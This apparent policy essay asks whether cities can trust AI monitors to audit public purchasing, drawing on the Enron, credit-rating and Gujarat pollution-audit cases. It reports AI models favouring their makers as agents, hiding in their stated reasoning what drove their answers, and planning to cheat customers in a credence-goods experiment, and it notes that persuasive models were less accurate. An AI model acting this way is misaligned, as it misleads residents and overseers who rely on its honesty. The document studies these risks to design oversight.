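The first four results are too large to be chance, while the last three are consistent with no bias. Finke and Casper can't tell whether the companies intended the bias. A model might pick it up from text that employees wrote, or develop it on its own. At all four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model showed the least. The bias could really be shrinking, or newer models could be better at recognising a test.

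The bias depends on the task. Finke and Casper found none when models acted as judges, though the judges weren't told which company's model had written each answer. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) studied which company's services models choose when they write software. Google's models showed favouritism in this study, though they had shown none about the news. Compared with unaffiliated models, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google's services slightly less often when it answered a single question, but 16 percentage points more often when it worked as an agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed no measurable bias on single questions but a 7-point bias as an agent. A city should therefore test a monitor in the setting where it will work.

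A company's name alone may cause part of a model's bias toward its maker. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred whichever company they were told had made them, even a fictitious one. Removing company names from records before a monitor reads them might reduce this bias, but it would also hide facts the monitor needs, such as that the mayor's brother owns a supplier.

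These effects are mostly small, and a bias of 0.04 wouldn't stop a model from reporting that a number is wrong. They matter more for questions of interpretation, such as whether an AI company's incident was a harmless glitch or a sign of neglect. No single conversation would reveal the bias, and Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to measure it.

### When the watched company sells the watching

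AI companies are among the institutions that most need oversight. If one company supplies both the city's purchasing agents and their monitor, an honest report from the monitor may lose the company a customer. The company may also have much larger customers to please. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, so a city auditor's account is worth very little next to a big contractor's. Nobody has documented a supplier softening a monitor to please a customer, but accountants have faced the same temptation to please their clients for a century.

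In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for consulting and other services. When one of Andersen's experts objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account. Enron collapsed in December 2001, and Andersen, which had shredded documents about Enron, collapsed soon after.

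Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required a company's independent directors, instead of its managers, to choose the auditor. It also created a public board to inspect the auditors, funded by a levy on listed companies. The audited company still pays the auditor. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. The inspectors pick risky audits, so the average audit is probably better.

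Arthur Andersen's fall left four large accounting firms instead of five. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of putting the firm on trial. Many people had worried that a conviction would leave only three. A government that depended on two or three AI companies for its own oversight would have the same reason to treat them leniently.

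Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, have a similar conflict because the borrower usually pays for the rating. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced yearly inspections of the agencies and required regulators to stop using ratings in their rules, but borrowers still choose and pay the agency.

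More competition doesn't remove this conflict of interest and can make it worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the years when a third credit rating agency, Fitch, took business from the two leaders. Ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well, apparently because borrowers could shop around for a lenient rating.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, instead changed who chose and paid pollution auditors. Factories normally hired their own, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors earned a fixed fee from a common fund and faced occasional rechecks. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much each one helped.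 But it suggests that the city's purchasing department shouldn't choose the monitor that watches its own agents, however many suppliers compete for the contract.

### Reasons to worry less

An independent auditor wants an accurate monitor and can leave a supplier whose product is poor. Krier expects the risk of losing customers to keep suppliers honest. He argues that AI has far weaker network effects than social media, because a model is no less useful to one customer when another leaves. He thinks switching costs are close to zero, so users will quickly identify and abandon agents that don't serve them.

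The market has changed fast enough to support part of this argument. Google's share of business spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google's models then attracted more spending than Anthropic's on 30 November 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. This is evidence from a single day on a platform designed for switching. But average prices there had fallen 83% since January, which would be unlikely if suppliers could charge whatever they liked.

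Open weights also limit what suppliers can do. Once an auditor has downloaded a model, the developer can't withdraw it, raise its price or alter it. Nolan (2026) notes in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching the model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). At half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so running the model requires a high-end AI server. A large city could rent such a server, and a small city could buy access from any of the companies that host the model.

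Krier's argument works best for faults that customers can see, such as a price rise or a refused request. Customers won't notice a monitor that is slightly biased toward its maker. Switching is also harder for an auditor than for someone who wants help with an email, because the auditor has to test the new monitor before relying on it. Open weights don't remove bias, as DeepSeek's result shows, but they let outsiders test the same model for as long as they like.

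### Regulators that can't test their tools

Britain and the United States have government institutes that can test a new model within days of its release, but most countries don't. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez et al., 2026) argues that public institutions in Latin America use AI built almost entirely elsewhere and have no independent way to test it, so they rely on what the vendor tells them. For example, a model trained mainly on American case law may miss the structure of an Argentine civil filing and still produce a confident summary.

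Buying a test from abroad doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide which answers are correct under local law and in the local language. Daniel and colleagues say that writing one good test takes a subject specialist, a machine learning engineer, a statistician and a software developer. Subject specialists, whose judgement matters most, usually lack the other skills. Daniel and colleagues propose a shared regional collection of open tests that any institution can rerun whenever a new model appears. Their diagnosis is plausible, though they have an interest in it because they are building that collection.

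A shared test is another public good, so each country has a reason to let others do the work. Daniel and colleagues leave open who would maintain the tests and who would pay for the computing.

These countries also have less say if something goes wrong. An American agency that lost access to Claude could seek relief in an American court, but an audit office in Bolivia would have no vote in the United States or China if either government pressured its supplier.

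### Public models, guaranteed access and second suppliers

| Remedy | Loss of access | High prices | Unannounced changes | Bias towards the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open or public model on public computers | Prevents it | Leaves only computing costs | Prevents them | Makes it easier to test |
| Legal right of access for auditors | Prevents it if courts act quickly | Helps only if the law limits the price | Helps only if the law requires notice | Little effect |
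| Two or more suppliers | Leaves a replacement | Gives some bargaining power | Can reveal them | Can reveal it |

In September 2025, two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released a public model, Apertus, along with its weights and details of its training data. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi, and was well behind the leading models at its release. Governments could get a more capable monitor by running someone else's open model on public computers, as long as companies keep releasing such models. Either way, the government would be supplying the tool used to monitor it, so an independent audit office should control that tool.

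A right of access lets companies keep their best models but stops them from choosing who may use those models for inspections. Krier suggests publicly funded vouchers for AI agents, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, and auditors could receive something similar. The European Union already gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine came more than two and a half years after X ended free access, too late to help a project that had already lost its staff.

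Requiring a second supplier is quicker, since many businesses already pay for two. It does less to catch honest mistakes than to catch bias in a supplier's own favor. Models from different companies share many of their errors, but there is no evident reason for xAI's models to be biased toward Anthropic. Finke and Casper recommend that journalists and researchers use AI from more than one company for politically sensitive work.

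The second monitor could be an open model. At the average prices above, running it on everything the closed model processes would add about 19% to the bill, and the city would have a replacement if it lost access to the closed model. Someone would still have to investigate the cases where the two models' results differ. If they differed on 2% of a million purchases, that would be 20,000 cases, so the city would need to check a sample and pay someone other than the two suppliers to do it.

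## Can citizens trust AI audits they cannot check?

Suppose the city buys monitors from two suppliers and pays an outside inspector to look into the cases where the monitors' results differ. At the end of the year, the city publishes an AI audit with the conclusion that 99% of its purchases were in order. A resident can read the audit in ten minutes but can't tell whether it is right. To find out, the resident would need the invoices, engineering knowledge and weeks of work that the audit was meant to make unnecessary.

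Economists would call an audit that citizens can't check a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Dulleck, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrasts such goods with clothes, which shoppers can inspect before they pay, and with wine, which they can judge once they drink it. A driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part. Audits are harder to judge than repairs because residents can't tell whether the auditor missed a fraud or there was none.

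A dishonest seller of credence goods can do too little, do too much, or charge for work it didn't do. The supplier of an AI audit could skip half the records, flag hundreds of trivial faults to look thorough, or bill for its best model while running a cheap one.

Residents can mistakenly believe a bad audit or dismiss a good one. A campaign to raise confidence in AI audits would make the second mistake less common and the first more common. For this reason, the philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust.

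*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested AI systems as sellers of credence goods. In each market, four experts competed for four customers who had either a small problem or a big one, and only the expert could tell which. A treatment that fixed only small problems cost the expert 2 points, one that fixed both cost 6, and a cured customer received 10. When language models played both sides and experts weren't liable for failed treatments, no transaction succeeded, because the AI experts set high prices and intended to cheat, and the AI customers stayed away. Human customers were also warier of AI experts than of human ones unless the experts were liable.

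The markets worked much better when human experts could delegate to an AI, choose its objective (such as the greatest total gain for both sides) and show customers that choice. When customers couldn't see the objective, the improvement disappeared. But customers in the experiment could rely on what they saw being the AI's real objective, and residents have no such assurance about the city's monitor.

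### Do a model's reasons show what drove its answer?

People can judge an AI audit without redoing it by reading its reasons, but those reasons may leave out what influenced the model. In 2025 Anthropic tested for such omissions by asking models multiple-choice questions, then adding a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When models switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation doesn't necessarily disclose what influenced the answer.

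In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Residents usually see only the final answer, so an inspector who can read the reasoning could learn much more. The exact rates depend on the scoring method. Young had earlier found that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

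These tests may be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to notice a sound argument, which it then sets out. But if the hint was that the mayor likes the contractor, residents would want to know about it even if the argument was sound.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes testing each step of the reasoning by replacing it with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, that step was irrelevant. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that explanations can become more plausible without becoming more faithful, so such tests may become more important as models improve.

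Some stated reasons are easy to check. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between candidates described in short profiles and explain what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the cases where a model named something specific, the profile already contained it. Anyone could catch that mistake by reading the profile. When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one set of tests, this changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but other sets gave mixed results. Stated reasons therefore seem to affect the choice some of the time.

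An inspector can also run experiments to find out what influences a model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an AI investigator that edits a prompt, reruns the model and measures whether its behaviour changes. For example, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors. A city could change a contractor's name and rerun its monitor to see whether the result changes.

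Each investigation costs $1 to $2, so investigating a million verdicts would cost up to $2 million, while a random hundred would cost at most $200. But the inspector needs access to the exact model the city uses. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. None of the three tools they tried for reading a model's internal activity helped another AI predict the experiments' results.

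Residents could check an AI's citations instead of its reasoning, but a citation helps only those who open it. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious problem with sources in 31%, such as a claim credited to an article that didn't make it. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers, and the assistants were consumer versions from the spring of 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how often today's best models go wrong.

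### How people respond to AI fact-checks

DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed Americans 40 political headlines, some of them with fact-checks by ChatGPT. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but it labeled 65% of the true ones uncertain and another 20% false. Overall, its checks didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. People became more doubtful of true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false, and more inclined to believe false ones it had labeled uncertain.

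Later studies used better models and found larger benefits. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the AI's claims as true. In a more recent experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, AI fact-checks also made beliefs more accurate, but reactions to Grok's checks split along party lines when people knew Grok had written them.

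In all these experiments, people's beliefs moved at least partly in the direction the AI pointed. That is good when the AI is right, but Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The fact that residents find an audit convincing is therefore poor evidence that it is correct.

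People's stated trust in AI also differs from how they use it. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet 66% of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it. Residents could therefore tell pollsters they distrust their city's AI audit and still act on its findings without checking them.

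### The Gujarat experiment

Neither explanations nor public confidence shows that an audit deserves trust, so residents need another reason to expect an honest one. The best evidence on how to motivate auditors to be honest comes from the Gujarat experiment, which stopped factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, got randomly assigned auditors, who worked under new rules:

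- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure 20% of the auditors' readings again.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system and paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. That was less than it usually cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably making them up.

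The re-checks supported this suspicion. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of the limit, but re-checks found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

False reports fell 80% under the new rules, but auditors still reported pollution just below the limit at too many plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

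The plants under the new rules also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This makes sense because the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was only slightly over.

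Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. For example, if auditors were paid a higher fee but not re-checked, they could keep the extra money and still take a bribe. Auditors reported much more pollution just as the accuracy bonuses began, which is some separate evidence for paying by accuracy.

### What carries over to AI audits

A city could easily use software to assign each department one of several approved monitors at random. If the city also paid for the monitors from a common fund, no supplier could win business by being lenient. This would remove a conflict of interest but not the blind spots the monitors share.

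The bonus would have to go to the AI's supplier, because a finished model behaves the same way whoever pays for it. The supplier decides which model to run, how many records to give it and how long to let it work. A supplier that expected re-checks would have reason to make those choices well, just as an audit firm in Gujarat could decide to take more care when a re-check became likely.

Re-checks transfer best to audits of things that someone else can measure again. The colleges typically took their readings about ten days after the auditor, in the same places and with the same methods. An inspector can likewise drill into a road to measure the asphalt. But if an audit concludes that an official acted in good faith, a second reviewer can only offer another opinion.

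The Gujarat audits also show the danger of pricing an audit below the cost of the work it requires. AI lowers the cost of reading invoices but not of drilling into roads, so a very cheap AI audit may be a sign that nobody visited the site.

### How many re-checks are enough?

If a share *f* of an audit's findings is false, the chance that *n* random re-checks include at least one false finding is

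1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of findings that are false | Re-checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If residents check 59 randomly chosen findings and all are correct, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the rest are false, however large the audit is.

Missed frauds take far more work to find. Suppose 10,000 of a million purchases are fraudulent, and the monitor catches 9,000 of them with no false alarms. It clears the remaining 991,000, including the 1,000 frauds it missed, which make up about 0.1% of the cleared purchases. An inspector would have to re-check nearly 3,000 cleared purchases at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one fraud. At an hour each, that would take one person about 20 months.

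Re-checks can also deter cheating, but only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. In Gujarat, an auditor who invented the readings would have saved roughly 26,000 rupees. With a one-in-five chance of a re-check, the penalty must exceed 130,000 rupees, nearly three times the audit fee, to make cheating unprofitable. The penalty can be the loss of future work.

Residents also need to know that nobody steered the sample towards safe cases. Election officials in Colorado roll ten-sided dice in public to produce the number that determines which ballots they re-check. A city could do the same after its auditor had published its findings. Residents would still have to trust the inspector who reports what the re-checks found.

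### Audits by opposing sides

The contractor and a firm that lost the bidding could each commission an AI audit of the road contract. If both audits put the asphalt at 40,000 tonnes, a resident can probably believe the figure, because one side would have gained by disputing it. AI debate relies on the same conflict of interest.

Relying on opponents to check each other fails when they are secretly cooperating. Firms that take turns winning contracts have no reason to expose one another. When an overcharge costs each person only twenty dollars, there may be nobody willing to pay for an audit. A rich contractor can also afford a better audit than a small rival can. If the two audits differ, someone both sides accept has to decide between them.

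### Proofs that a machine can check

Some claims don't need a trusted auditor because a computer can verify a proof of them. The proof spells out every logical step, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or whether they were honest. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof used about 200,000 lines to show that 8,700 lines of code met their specification. AI can now do much of the work of writing such proofs.

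A city could use this method to prove that its benefits software follows the formula in the law. But somebody has to translate the law into logic, and if they made a mistake, a valid proof would not show that the software follows the law. The proof also can't show that people entered their true incomes, or that the contractor didn't pay a bribe, which isn't a claim about software.

A different kind of proof could stop a supplier from billing for its best model while running a cheap one. The supplier first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model. With each verdict, it supplies a short proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the verdict from the stated records. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the model. But the proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by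 today's standards.

Secure chips can confirm which model is running at much lower cost, but residents have to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers protected by Intel and AMD security features. The attack required physical access to the server, which the company running the monitor would have.

Both methods show which model ran, but not whether the model is any good or whether the city gave it all the invoices. Residents also need software to verify the proofs. Obadia (2026), who wrote ARIA's plan, hopes AI agents will do this checking cheaply for their owners. Such an agent would also be a credence good, but residents could at least choose one the city hadn't supplied.

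### A record of past accuracy

People who know no meteorology can still judge a weather forecaster by how often it rains when the forecast said it would. Citizens could judge an auditor the same way if it published every finding and, later, whether each one proved correct.

Most audit findings, though, are never proved right or wrong, as a forecast is by the next day's weather. If courts settle 20 of an auditor's 1,000 findings and uphold 19, its record is 95%, but with so few cases, chance alone means its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. Disputed findings also aren't typical of the rest. Suppliers replace their models every few months, so a record may describe a model that is no longer in use. Re-checking a random sample of findings would give a fairer score, as long as someone other than the supplier kept it.

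### Deference to audit

Judges face the same problem as residents, since they can't check an AI system themselves. Caputo rejects simply requiring agencies to explain each AI decision, because an agency could give a plausible explanation that had little to do with the real cause. His alternative, deference to audit, would also require independent verification that the agency's audits met the set standard. Challengers could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed.

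The court then relies on the auditors. Caputo would combine audit units inside each agency with outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, and a central reviewer for systems with large effects. He accepts that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the people they audit. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), the public also tends not to find internal auditors credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the results.

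Independent auditing of AI is still at an early stage. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure in which outsiders interview everyone from managers to the people an AI system affects, then score the system against a list of good practices. They have tried it on two systems and asked six experts for their views. The results were encouraging but don't show that a high score means an AI system is reliable.

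Deference also makes the auditor's certificate valuable, so agencies would have a reason to shop for lenient auditors, as borrowers did for credit ratings. Caputo's rule would need Gujarat's safeguards to stop them. He also accepts that his proposal fails if audit costs rise in proportion to the systems' complexity.

### Who pays for someone everyone believes?

| Method | What residents can confirm | Whom they still have to believe | Who could pay |
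|---|---|---|---|
| Random re-checks | That the draw was random | The inspector | Audited bodies, through a fixed levy |
| Opposing audits | What both sides accept | The judge of what they dispute | The two sides, if both can afford it |
| Proof about software | That the proof is valid | Whoever put the rule into logic | The software's maker |
| Proof of which model ran | That the fingerprint matches | Whoever tested the model and supplied the records | The supplier |
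| Record of accuracy | The published score | Whoever decides which findings were right | A public body |
| Deference to audit | That an auditor approved the system | The auditor and whoever set the standard | Taxpayers |

In every row, a person or institution with a reputation for honesty still has a job to do. The job may be small. If a re-check takes an hour and costs $100, the 59 re-checks cost $5,900, which is about half a cent for each of the city's million residents, but no single resident has reason to pay all of it.

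A levy on the audited bodies avoids this problem, as long as they can't choose who receives the money. The researchers raised the funds in the Gujarat experiment. The whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own spending on pollution equipment, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

The regulator adopted the new system across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and the plants pay a fixed fee. The regulator's leaders had also approved independent re-checks, but 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that these hadn't begun. No official gave a reason, though 3ie suspects a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Four years after the reform, the regulator's staff were reading the audit reports instead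 of sending anyone to measure the pollution again.
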